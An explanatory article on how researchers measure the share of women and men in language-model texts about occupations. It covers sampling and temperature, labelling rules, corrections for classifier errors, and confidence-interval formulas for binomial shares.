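# Measuring the share of women and men in language model texts about occupations, and putting confidence intervals on it

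## What is measured when a model writes about people in different jobs

A large language model generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When asked for a short story about a nurse, it will usually make the nurse a woman or a man, although the request didn't specify a gender. Researchers use this to study gender bias. They write an occupation prompt, which asks for a text about a person in a named job without stating the person's gender. They send it to the model many times and count the women and men in the resulting texts. The model's gender share for that occupation is the proportion of texts about a woman (or a man), among those the researchers could label.

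Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, did this on a small scale with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They used the prompt "Write a short 'day in the life' story about a [profession]" to collect ten stories for each of nine jobs in each of four countries, 360 in all, with a separate account and network location for each country. For civil engineers in Germany, they got six women and four men. Whether GPT-3.5 leans towards women here, or another ten stories could easily have come out the other way, depends on where the variation between stories comes from.

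### Why the same prompt gives a woman in one text and a man in the next

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes how a model generates text. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model and decoder repeat these steps, starting from the longer text, until the output is complete.

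Suppose a story about a lawyer begins "Every morning" and the next token will almost certainly be "she", with probability 0.6, or "he", with probability 0.4. Over many stories, the decoder will write "she" about six times in ten. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the rest of the story, which makes "her briefcase" likely after "she" and "his briefcase" likely after "he". One early draw can therefore settle the character's gender for the whole text. In other stories, a first name settles it.

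Temperature is a number, T, that controls how evenly the decoder spreads its draws. The decoder divides every score by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. In the lawyer example, "she" has probability 0.60 at T = 1, about 0.69 at T = 0.5 and about 0.55 at T = 2. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also describes greedy decoding, where the decoder always picks the most likely token. Every story would then use "she", and a 60–40 split would look like 100–0. A researcher who lowers the temperature to reduce noise therefore also changes the share being measured.

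Researchers cannot always set the temperature or obtain token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model allows temperature changes and access to token probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". Fixing the seed, the starting point of the random number generator, does not help much either. Hydari and Iqbal point out that on a managed service, the way the provider batches requests can shift the probabilities slightly even with a fixed seed. Even an exact repeat would only return the same sample of texts.

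### The probability and the observed share

Researchers want to estimate the probability that a text is about a woman, given a particular model, prompt and settings, and given that the labelling rule can assign the person a gender. This probability is fixed but unknown, and changing the wording of the prompt or the temperature changes it. Researchers estimate it with the observed share, which is the number of women divided by the number of women and men in a finite set of texts. The observed share will almost never equal the probability exactly.

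For very short outputs, the shares can be calculated directly instead of estimated from samples. In one test in *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) gave models only a phrase such as "accountant is". They added up the next-word probabilities of eleven male words and of eleven female words, then rescaled the two totals to sum to one. They put no error bars on the result because nothing is drawn at random. This method works only where the provider exposes the probabilities, which ruled out two of their nine models.

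Computing the exact probability that a story is about a woman is infeasible, because it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible story about a woman. Hydari and Iqbal note that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just twenty tokens. Lum and colleagues therefore drew a sample, as is usual for long texts, with 30 texts per occupation and task for most models and 64 for the rest.

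Separate requests to an unchanged model behave like separate tosses of a coin. For a fair coin, the true share of heads is known to be one half, but ten tosses give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time and six or more heads 38% of the time. The sampling error is the difference between the share of heads in one batch of tosses and one half.

The true value for a language model is unknown, so the error in any particular sample is unknown too. The typical size of that error can still be calculated, and is called the standard error. For the share of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, the standard error is 16 percentage points. It falls to 5 points for a hundred tosses and 1.6 points for a thousand, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tosses. The standard deviation of single tosses instead describes how much heads and tails (1 and 0) scatter around one half,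 and it stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of tosses.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Say a hundred tosses gave 56 heads. Going about two standard errors either way produces a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 66%. The "95%" describes the method. If a thousand people each tossed the coin a hundred times and each worked out such a range, about 950 of the ranges would contain one half and about 50 would miss it. (Several formulas exist, and the choice matters most when texts are few or the share is close to 0 or 1.)

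Six women among ten German civil engineers is hardly evidence of a lean, because a model equally likely to write about a woman or a man would produce six or more women 38% of the time. Talukdar and Salmani present their counts as descriptive frequencies, without intervals, so readers have to account for this uncertainty themselves.

### Why anyone counts

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows Kate Crawford in distinguishing allocational harm from representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources unfairly between groups. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, and includes stereotyping (repeating common, often negative, depictions) and under-representation (a disproportionately low presence). In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) argue that representational harm can contribute to allocational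 harm, since a stereotyped link between a group and a job may affect who seems suitable in hiring.

Gender shares can show both stereotyping and under-representation, and a model can have one without the other. A model can stereotype heavily and still produce equal numbers of women and men, for example by making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man. If it instead writes 80% women in every job, it under-represents men but treats nurses and carpenters alike. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar skew toward women in the ten models it covers, with female characters in typically 65% to more than 80% of stories.

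The worry is most concrete when people use the texts unedited. Lum and colleagues chose three such uses. Parents ask for bedtime stories, which may influence what jobs a child thinks are open to her. Designers ask for personas, short sketches of imaginary users, and a lopsided set could affect whose needs a product serves. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) covers such personas in 41 occupations. Language teachers ask for practice paragraphs, from which newcomers pick up social norms along with pronouns. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) adds the case of a parent who asks for a story "for my daughter" without mentioning her interests, leaving the model to choose the roles. These uses could plausibly lead to harm, but Lum and colleagues say they did not test effects on people, and a gender share alone cannot show such effects.

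Gender and occupation are also the pairing researchers use most often. Lum and colleagues put it at about 17% of bias evaluations, citing a review by Weidinger and colleagues (2023), *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. That share comes from a small count. Of the 83 evaluations of representational harm that the review found up to October 2023, across text, images and other media, 14 covered binary gender and occupation, and only six of those covered nothing else.

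### The first measurements

Early work ran the test in the opposite direction, giving the model a gender and leaving the job open. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and an older Google model openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They used five openings about work and six groups defined by gender, race or sexual orientation, with 500 texts per group. They scored each text for "regard", meaning whether it would make people think well or badly of the group, and did not count jobs. The scores came from a classifier trained on 212 texts annotated by people. In GPT-2's texts about work, negative regard was more common for women than for men, and they note that "prostitute" came up frequently.

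The text of the paper gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons. With 500 independent texts, the standard error of any share would be at most 2.2 percentage points, so sampling error was probably not the main problem. The classifier matched the human annotation on only about 79% of the texts about work, and a larger sample would not correct that. Kirk and colleagues later returned to GPT-2, generating 7,000 texts for each of their basic openings, 396,000 in total, for "greater statistical robustness", and counted the jobs directly. Eight jobs made up half of the output for women, compared with sixteen for men.

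*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and measured the probabilities of male words (man, male) and female words (woman, female) coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. The logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability, averaged over all occupations, was −1.11. If this is the natural logarithm, female words were typically about a third as likely as male words. When "competent" was added before the occupation, as in "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, which makes female words about an eighth as likely. With "incompetent" the average was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

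The section on gender reports no interval, and for a single occupation it needs none, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. That does not make the averages exact in any wider sense. They depend on which 388 occupations went in and on the wording around them. When Microsoft and Nvidia ran a similar test on their own model, described in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), they used 323 occupations, found 78% leaning male and an average of −0.77, and set these figures beside GPT-3's. Treat each list as an independent random draw from some larger pool of jobs, and the standard error of the five-point gap is about three points, too large to rule out chance. (The lists may well overlap, in which case this overstates the uncertainty; only a comparison on the same jobs would settle it.)

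The choice of words to count can change how much bias is measured. DeepMind's researchers tested their model Gopher on 76 occupations for *Scaling Language Models* (2021) and found substantially less bias when they counted only "male" and "female" than when they added up all 28 gendered terms on their list.

### From a list of jobs to a published claim

All of these studies, old and new, follow much the same steps. Researchers pick occupations, write prompts, generate texts, label them, compute a share for each occupation, combine the shares into a score, compare the score with another model's or with a reference share such as one half, and make a claim. Every step can introduce error, and only some of it is sampling error.

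Lum and colleagues took 40 occupations from an existing benchmark, half with a female majority and half with a male one. Another list could give a different score. Their main analysis used one wording for each of the three tasks. They used 30 texts per occupation, so each occupation's share has random error, like the share of heads in 30 coin tosses. They labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and female otherwise. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns, so the shares describe only the remaining texts. Averaging over occupations can hide biases in opposite directions, which is one reason they computed three scores.

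They then calculated 95% confidence intervals, which many studies omit. The intervals are based on the number of texts per occupation and treat the jobs, the wording and the labels as fixed. The researchers also compared how the short next-word test and the longer tasks ranked the models, and concluded that picking the least biased model by the short test worked no better than picking at random. They caution that even their own tasks have limits, and write that a language teacher worried about gender balance would need to test for the use she has in mind.

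## Turning generated texts into counts of women and men

Researchers can measure the gender share by reading the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" straight from the model, or by sampling whole texts and labelling the gender of the person in each one. Reading the probabilities avoids labelling error but is practical only for very short outputs. Studies of stories, personas and biographies therefore need a labelling rule, and the choice of rule can shift the share by several percentage points.

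### Reading the probabilities from the model

The test that Lum and colleagues ran on phrases such as "accountant is" comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. If M is the total next-word probability of the male words ("he", "his", "boy" and so on) and F that of the female words, the rescaled figure is

male share = M / (M + F)

The division matters because few sentences continue with a male or female word. If the male words have a total probability of 0.003 after "accountant is" and the female words 0.002, the male share is 60%, even though the next word would be something else, such as "responsible", 99.5% of the time. In the 2024 version of their paper, Lum and colleagues note that a researcher could reach the same figure by sampling many completions and counting the listed words. In this example, only one completion in 200 would contain a word to count.

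The OccuGender benchmark, from *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025), uses prompts that lead more naturally to a gendered word, and it adds a third category. The prompts cover 40 jobs: the 20 with the highest share of women and the 20 with the highest share of men, among those the researchers picked from US labour statistics. Half of the 50 templates ask for the gender directly ("What is the [JOB]'s gender? Answer with one word."). The other half lead up to a pronoun, as in "I met a [JOB] the other day."

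For each gender, the researchers list the possible continuations. A continuation may consist of several tokens, so they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model splits "non-binary" into "non", "-" and "binary" with probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95, the whole word has probability 0.017. They add up the continuations for each gender to get P_m for male, P_f for female and P_d for a category they call "diverse", and then divide:

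share of gender g = P_g / (P_m + P_f + P_d)

(The list needs some care. If a model splits "herself" into "her" and "self", the probability of "her" already includes "herself", and listing both counts it twice.)

"Diverse" covers non-binary people and people whose gender the text leaves open, because "they" can mean either. How much this category matters depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open Google model, the templates that lead up to a pronoun gave 75.0% female, 9.2% male and 15.8% diverse in the female-dominated jobs. Leaving out the diverse part, as the BIG-bench formula does, would raise the female share to about 89%. The two kinds of template can also give different results. In the male-dominated jobs, Llama-2-7B gave 25.7% female when asked outright and 6.8% when it only had to continue with a pronoun.

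All ten models in that study are open, so anyone can read their probabilities. A commercial model's interface may return only text, or probabilities for just the few most likely tokens. In the second case, "she" may be missing from the list for a carpenter, and the researcher learns only that its probability was small. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "she" depends on that reasoning, which the model samples at random, so a single reading of the probability is also a random draw.

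### Labelling whole texts

The simplest labelling rule, used by Lum and colleagues, is to label each text by whichever gender's pronouns appear more often, with a tie counted as a woman. A tie could occur in a bedtime story about a girl who becomes a carpenter like her father, since the story may use "he" for the father as well as "she" for the girl.

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate counting method for personas and biographies covering 63 occupations. Their program counts female words ("she", "her", "hers", "herself", "female", "Ms." and "Mrs."), the corresponding male words, and the neutral words "they" and "their". It also checks for "nonbinary", "non-binary" or "they/them".

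- If none of these terms appears, the text is female when female words outnumber male words, and male in the opposite case. Neutral words play no part.
- If one of them appears, the text is non-binary when neutral words outnumber all gendered words together. It is female or male only when the words for that gender outnumber all the others together.
- Any other text gets no label, and the researchers drop it.

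Under this rule, a biography that uses "they" ten times and "her" once therefore counts as being about a woman, but would have no label without the "her".

A character's name can also indicate gender. In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a story opening that includes the main character's full name, 75 times per occupation, each time in a fresh session. They then looked up the names with nomquamgender, a software package that assigns a gender to a name. Using the main character's name avoids confusing that character with others in the story, such as a father or a patient, but names such as Alex or Robin fit either gender.

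A third approach uses a second language model to identify the person's gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) gave each narrative to flan-t5-xl, an older Google model, and asked it for the person's gender based on names, titles and pronouns. They took the probability of the first token of "male", "female" and "none", divided each by the sum of the three, and chose the label with the largest result. OccuGender uses the same kind of normalisation, but applies it to the model that writes the text. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak used a model instead of counting pronouns because 15.9% of the narratives they used for checking were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

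| Labelling rule | Texts used for the check | Correct | Wrong gender | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and titles (Mickel and colleagues) | Prompt stated the gender | 99.7–99.9% | under 0.01% | 0.07–0.33% |
| Name lookup (Chen, Zhan and colleagues) | 2,000 stories labelled by hand | 98.35% | 1.65%, including any without a label | – |
| flan-t5-xl (Gadhia and colleagues) | 9,600 narratives whose prompt stated the gender | 90.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

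These figures can't be used to rank the rules, because each team checked its rule on different texts. Mickel and colleagues got nearly perfect results for pronoun counting, but on texts from prompts such as "Generate a persona of a carpenter who is a woman", for which a model will almost always write "she". When the prompt left the gender open, the same rule could label only 80.5% of texts from GPT-3.5, 94.3% from GPT-4o-mini and 98.2% from Llama-3.1-70b. The texts it couldn't label, about a fifth of GPT-3.5's, were of a kind that hardly occurred in the validation set.

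The check by Chen, Zhan and colleagues is better in this respect, since people read actual stories from the study. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one gender. An accuracy of 98.35% on 2,000 stories means 33 mistakes. Suppose 300 of those stories were about men, which is plausible given that most characters in the study were women. If all 33 mistakes were men labelled as women, the rule would mislabel 11% of the men and none of the women.

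The classifier left only 4.0% of the narratives unlabeled, although 15.9% had no gendered pronouns. So at least 11.9% of all narratives got a gender label despite having no gendered pronouns. These labels may be based on a name or a title. They may also be based on the job, which would be worse, because a classifier that labels nurses as women by default puts the stereotype into the measurement. Comparing its error rates for male and female nurses would show whether this happens.

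### What happens when texts have no label

Most studies drop texts that the rule cannot label, so the gender share describes only the labeled texts. Gadhia and colleagues make this explicit by calling their results "conditional on a binary label".

Dropping unlabelled texts shifts the share of women unless texts about women and texts about men are equally likely to get a label. Suppose a model writes about women half the time, and the rule labels 98% of the texts about women but only 80% of those about men. Out of 100 texts, it labels 49 as about women and 40 as about men, so the observed share of women is 55%. Two models with different labelling rates can therefore show different shares even if they write about women equally often.

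The number of labelled texts is also random. If each of 30 texts has an 80% chance of getting a label, the researcher will have 24 labelled texts on average, and usually between 20 and 28. For an even split between women and men, the standard error of the share rises from 9.1 points with 30 texts to 10.2 points with 24. Once the labelling is done, the usual formulas still work for the conditional share if the researcher uses 24, not 30, as the sample size.

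Bounds on the share of women account for the possible genders in the unlabelled texts, which a smaller sample size alone does not. Suppose 30 texts describe 15 women, 9 men and 6 people whose gender the rule could not determine. The share of women among the labelled texts is 15/24, or 62.5%. If all six unlabelled people were men, the share would be 15/30, or 50%, and if all six were women, it would be 21/30, or 70%. In general, with W women and U unlabelled texts out of n, the share lies between W/n and (W + U)/n.

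The bounds are always U/n apart, which is 20 percentage points here. Collecting 3,000 texts instead of 30 would not narrow them if a fifth still had no label. Reading the unlabelled texts can narrow them, and reading six takes a few minutes. The bounds also leave out sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

These bounds make sense only if each unlabelled person is a woman or a man in the text and the rule missed it. A first-person story may contain no clue to the narrator's gender. A refusal, where the model declines to write the text or asks a question instead, contains no person. Counting either case as a possible woman or man would exaggerate the uncertainty, so reporting their number separately is more informative.

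Some researchers prompt the model again when an answer is unusable. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, retried up to twice when a model gave no name or a non-human one. If the retries are independent, this estimates the same share among usable answers as dropping the unusable ones would, but keeps the sample larger. We still can't tell who would have appeared in the missing answers. Even with retries, the four models each gave between 9,407 and 9,598 usable Persian names out of 9,600, compared with all 9,600 in English.

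### "They", non-binary people and languages without "he" and "she"

Singular "they" is the hardest case for a two-way count. Suppose that 30 texts about a librarian include 20 with "they", 8 with "she" and 2 with "he". Of the texts with "she" or "he", 80% are about women, but there are only ten of them. Of all 30 texts, 27% are about women, 7% about men and 67% about people of unstated gender. The 80% makes the model look heavily skewed, and readers who see only that figure can't tell that most of the texts leave gender unstated.

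Even researchers who set out to include more genders sometimes leave out "they". Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, consider eleven groups of pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". Their occupation score excludes "they" because most models write it so often that it "would largely skew the results". The score measures how far a model is from using the remaining ten groups equally often. By their formula, a model that writes "he" in half its texts and "she" in the other half gets 0.6 out of 1, so an even split between women and men still counts as fairly unequal. The score is a different quantity from a gender share and should not be compared with one.

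The pronoun "they" is not enough to label a character non-binary, because writers also use it when they don't specify a character's gender. Mickel and colleagues require an explicit term, which keeps ordinary uses of "they" out of the non-binary count but misses characters who go by "they" throughout without comment. The zero non-binary share that Mickel and colleagues report for two of their three models is therefore partly a result of this rule. OccuGender instead puts all characters referred to as "they" into one category. Name lookup and the flan-t5 classifier have no non-binary label.

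Persian, like Finnish and Turkish, uses a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so counting pronouns can't separate women from men. Kalhor and Bahrak therefore asked the models to suggest a name for a person in a given job, 100 times per job. They looked up each name in two commercial services, Genderize.io and Namsor, and consulted Iran's official name register when the two disagreed, which happened for 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones.

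They also checked 200 randomly chosen names by hand. In Persian, Genderize.io was right for 95% and Namsor for 86%; in English, the figures were 98% and 97.5%. With only 200 names, Genderize.io's 95% in Persian has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. Because both tools were less accurate in Persian, a difference between the two languages in the shares of women and men may partly reflect a difference in the quality of the labels.

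### Correcting the share for labelling errors

When a rule assigns the wrong gender, researchers can correct the share if they know how often this happens. Two rates describe the errors. Taking "woman" as the label of interest, sensitivity is the probability that the rule labels a text about a woman correctly, and specificity is the same probability for a text about a man. The rule's count of women includes women it got right and men it got wrong:

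observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Take the classifier of Gadhia and colleagues. After dropping the texts without a label, 5.5 out of every 96 remaining texts have the wrong gender, an error rate of 5.7%. Assume that this rate is the same for women and men, so that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.943. For an occupation in which 10% of the texts are about women, the observed share is

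0.10 × 0.943 + 0.90 × 0.057 = 0.146

or 14.6%. There are nine times as many men as women to mislabel, so far more men end up among the women than the other way round. A true share of 90% appears as 85.4% for the same reason, and a true share of 50% stays where it is. Symmetric errors pull every share towards one half and make a model look less stereotyped than it is.

Classification errors also shrink differences between occupations. In this example, the gap between the 10% and 90% occupations falls from 80 percentage points to about 71. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drugs, derives the general result that when two samples have the same error rates, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.886 here. If the error rates differ between the samples, the errors can also create a difference where none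 exists.

Generating more texts does not close the gap between an observed share of 14.6% and a true share of 10%. With 30 texts, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval will usually be wide enough to include the true share. With 3,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.64 points, and a typical interval runs from about 13.3% to 15.8%. Intervals this narrow will almost never include the true share.

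Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting for labelling errors turns a measured share of 14.6% women back into 10%. The correction can also give impossible answers. If only 3% of the texts about a carpenter are labelled "woman", the corrected share is −3%, because we would expect 5.7% of the texts to be mislabelled "woman" even if every carpenter were a man. Researchers usually report zero in such cases, but a clearly negative result may mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for this occupation. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, applies the same correction to the share of outputs that a classifier flags.

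The correction has a price. Dividing by 0.886 makes the standard error about 13% larger, and a weaker rule costs much more. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the divisor is 0.2 and the standard error becomes five times as large. Researchers also know the error rates only from a limited number of checked texts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. With n automatically labelled texts and m separate texts that people have labelled too, it amounts to

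(standard error)² = [p\*(1 − p\*)/n + (p·se(1 − se) + (1 − p)·sp(1 − sp))/m] / (se + sp − 1)²

where p\* is the observed share, p the true share, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity.

In the running example, with n = 3,000 and m = 200, the standard error of the corrected share would be 0.7 points if the error rates were known exactly, for an interval of about 8.6% to 11.4%. Estimating the error rates from 200 texts raises the standard error to 2.0 points and widens the interval to 6% to 14%. Even an unlimited number of automatic labels would lower the standard error only to about 1.9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from checking only 200 texts. With n = 30, the standard error is 7.3 points with known error rates and 7.5 with estimated ones, so checking more labels would barely reduce it.

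Researchers can also compute the interval with a resampling method called the bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a classifier that decides whether two peer-review comments make a similar point. The classifier was right on 61 of the 70 pairs that people had labelled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labelled not similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new random set of papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity based on those counts, and applied the correction. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. *Beyond survivorship bias* recommends a similar procedure and warns that the interval can become too wide to be useful when the classifier is weak.

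Correcting the counts with error rates from the checked texts assumes that those rates also hold for the texts in the study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that they may not if the checked texts are a convenience sample, and that the correction is then wrong. Texts with a stated gender are such a sample, since nobody has to read them to know the gender. A random sample of the study's own texts, labelled by hand, is safer, and ideally it is large enough to give separate error rates for different kinds of jobs.

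Such a sample also allows a simpler correction, prediction-powered inference, which does not need the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the classifier labels 14.6% of 3,000 texts as being about women. In another 200 texts, it labels 29 as being about women, while human readers label 20. The classifier overstates the share in those 200 texts by 4.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 14.6 − 4.5 = 10.1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also describe a tuned version that gives the automatic labels less weight when they are less reliable.

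In this example, their formulas give a standard error of 2.0 points with Rogan–Gladen, 1.8 with prediction-powered inference and about 1.5 with the tuned version. Using only the 200 hand labels would give 2.1. The 3,000 automatic labels add little precision because a 5.7% error rate is large next to a true share of 10%.

Many studies of occupations are small enough that researchers could read every text instead of relying on software. For example, 40 occupations with 30 texts each make 1,200 texts per model and task, fewer than the 2,000 stories that Chen, Zhan and colleagues labelled by hand to check their software.

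## How wide the interval is for a single occupation

Suppose a model writes 30 stories about a lawyer, and 21 of them are about women. The observed share is 70%, but the model's true probability of writing about a woman could easily be 60% or 80%. If the labels are correct and each story comes from a separate request with the same prompt, the number of women follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. With n texts and a probability p that each is about a woman, the probability of exactly k women is

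P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Even if p is exactly 0.7, a batch of 30 stories contains exactly 21 women only 16% of the time.

### The standard error and the sample sizes in use

Score each text 1 if it is about a woman and 0 if it is about a man. The average score is p. A text about a woman lies 1 − p above this average and a text about a man lies p below it, so the average squared distance (the variance) is

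p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For independent texts the variances add up, so the count of women has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides the variance by n², and the square root gives the standard error of the share:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5. With 30 texts, it is 9.1 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 5.5 points at p = 0.9. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, a distance called the half-width.

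| Texts per occupation | Example | Half-width at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Lum and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2 models | 17.9 points |
| 64 | Lum and colleagues, Google's PaLM models | 12.2 points |
| 75 | *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | 11.3 points |
| 100 | Kalhor and Bahrak | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | *Generating the Modal Worker*, DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | *Generating the Modal Worker*, other models | 1.0 point |

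With 30 texts, an occupation that the model splits evenly will quite often come out at 35% or 65% women. (Shares read directly from the model's probabilities have no sampling error, so they need no such interval.)

The formula holds only if the texts are independent, and in some designs they are not. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports results for 24 stories in each of 25 occupational groups. After its mitigation method was applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men. Independent stories with even odds would split 12–12 only 16% of the time, or in about four of the 25 groups, and the chance of 21 or more such splits is less than one in a trillion. The stories evidently depended on each other, which can happen when a model writes several in one answer. The binomial standard error,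 10 percentage points for 24 stories, would greatly overstate how much such a share varies. *Generating the Modal Worker* sent each request in a separate context to prevent this kind of balancing.

### Four formulas for the interval

The true p is unknown, so the standard error has to come from the data. There are four common ways to estimate it.

The Wald interval, also called the normal approximation, is the one in most textbooks. It puts the observed share p̂ in place of p:

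p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that when the number of texts n is large, the observed shares from repeated samples form a bell curve around the true share p. For 21 women in 30 texts, the standard error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from 53.6% to 86.4%.

The Wilson interval uses the same bell curve but computes the standard error differently. It goes through the possible values of p and keeps each one for which the observed share is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from p̂:

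|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the share we would get after adding z² (about 3.84) imaginary texts, half about women and half about men. In the lawyer example, the centre is 22.92 out of 33.84, or 67.7%, and the interval runs from 52.1% to 83.3%.

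The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the p at which 21 or more women would turn up in only 2.5% of samples, and its upper end is the p at which 21 or fewer would. Software finds both ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

lower end = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

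The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before anyone sees the texts. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at first, then counting k women and n − k men gives p a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Statisticians call it a credible interval rather than a confidence interval because, given the prior and these counts, p has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

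| Method | 21 women in 30 | 28 women in 30 | 0 women in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 53.6–86.4% | 84.4–102.3% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 52.1–83.3% | 78.7–98.2% | 0–11.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 50.6–85.3% | 77.9–99.2% | 0–11.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 52.0–83.3% | 78.6–98.0% | 0.1–11.2% |

For the lawyer, the four methods give nearly the same interval, and all four intervals exclude an even split. With 20 women instead of 21, all four would include it. With 30 texts, a 95% interval therefore excludes an even split only if at least 21 of them are about one gender.

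### When every text is about the same gender

The methods disagree most when the count is close to 0 or n, as it often is with gender shares. According to *Generating the Modal Worker*, models mostly assign one dominant gender to each occupation. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, the median share of men across 106 occupations was below 20% for all ten models and below 10% for some.

If a model writes 30 stories about a carpenter and all of them are about men, the observed share of women is 0, so p̂(1 − p̂) is 0 and the Wald interval has zero width. That would imply that the model never writes about a woman carpenter. But a model that does so 5% of the time would still produce 30 men in a row in 21% of samples. The Wilson interval, which extends up to 11.4%, is much more sensible.

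The bootstrap fails in the same way. It draws new samples of 30 from the 30 texts the researcher already has, and if all of those are about men, every new sample will be too.

For a zero count there is a shortcut, the rule of three. The probability of seeing no women in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 30 texts and no women, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the model writes about women less than about 10% of the time. The exact value is 9.5%. After 75 texts the bound is 4%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. To show that women make up less than 1% of the carpenters, a researcher needs 300 texts without a single woman.

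The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit than the Wilson interval because it is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% there. For a zero count, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or a little under 3.84/n. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, reports an upper limit of 5.6% for 0 out of 65 responses, where the rule of three would give 4.6%. Researchers can use either method as long as they say which one they used.

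Counts just above zero or just below the total cause a different problem. For 28 women in 30 stories, the Wald interval is 93.3% plus or minus 8.9 points, which ends at 102.3%. The interval is symmetric, and the formula doesn't keep it between 0% and 100%. With 30 texts, it goes outside that range for counts of 1 to 3 and 27 to 29. Cutting the error bar off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the lower end at 84.4%, almost six points above the Wilson interval's 78.7%. The Wilson interval extends further towards 50% than away from it, so researchers should report both ends instead of a single "plus or minus" figure.

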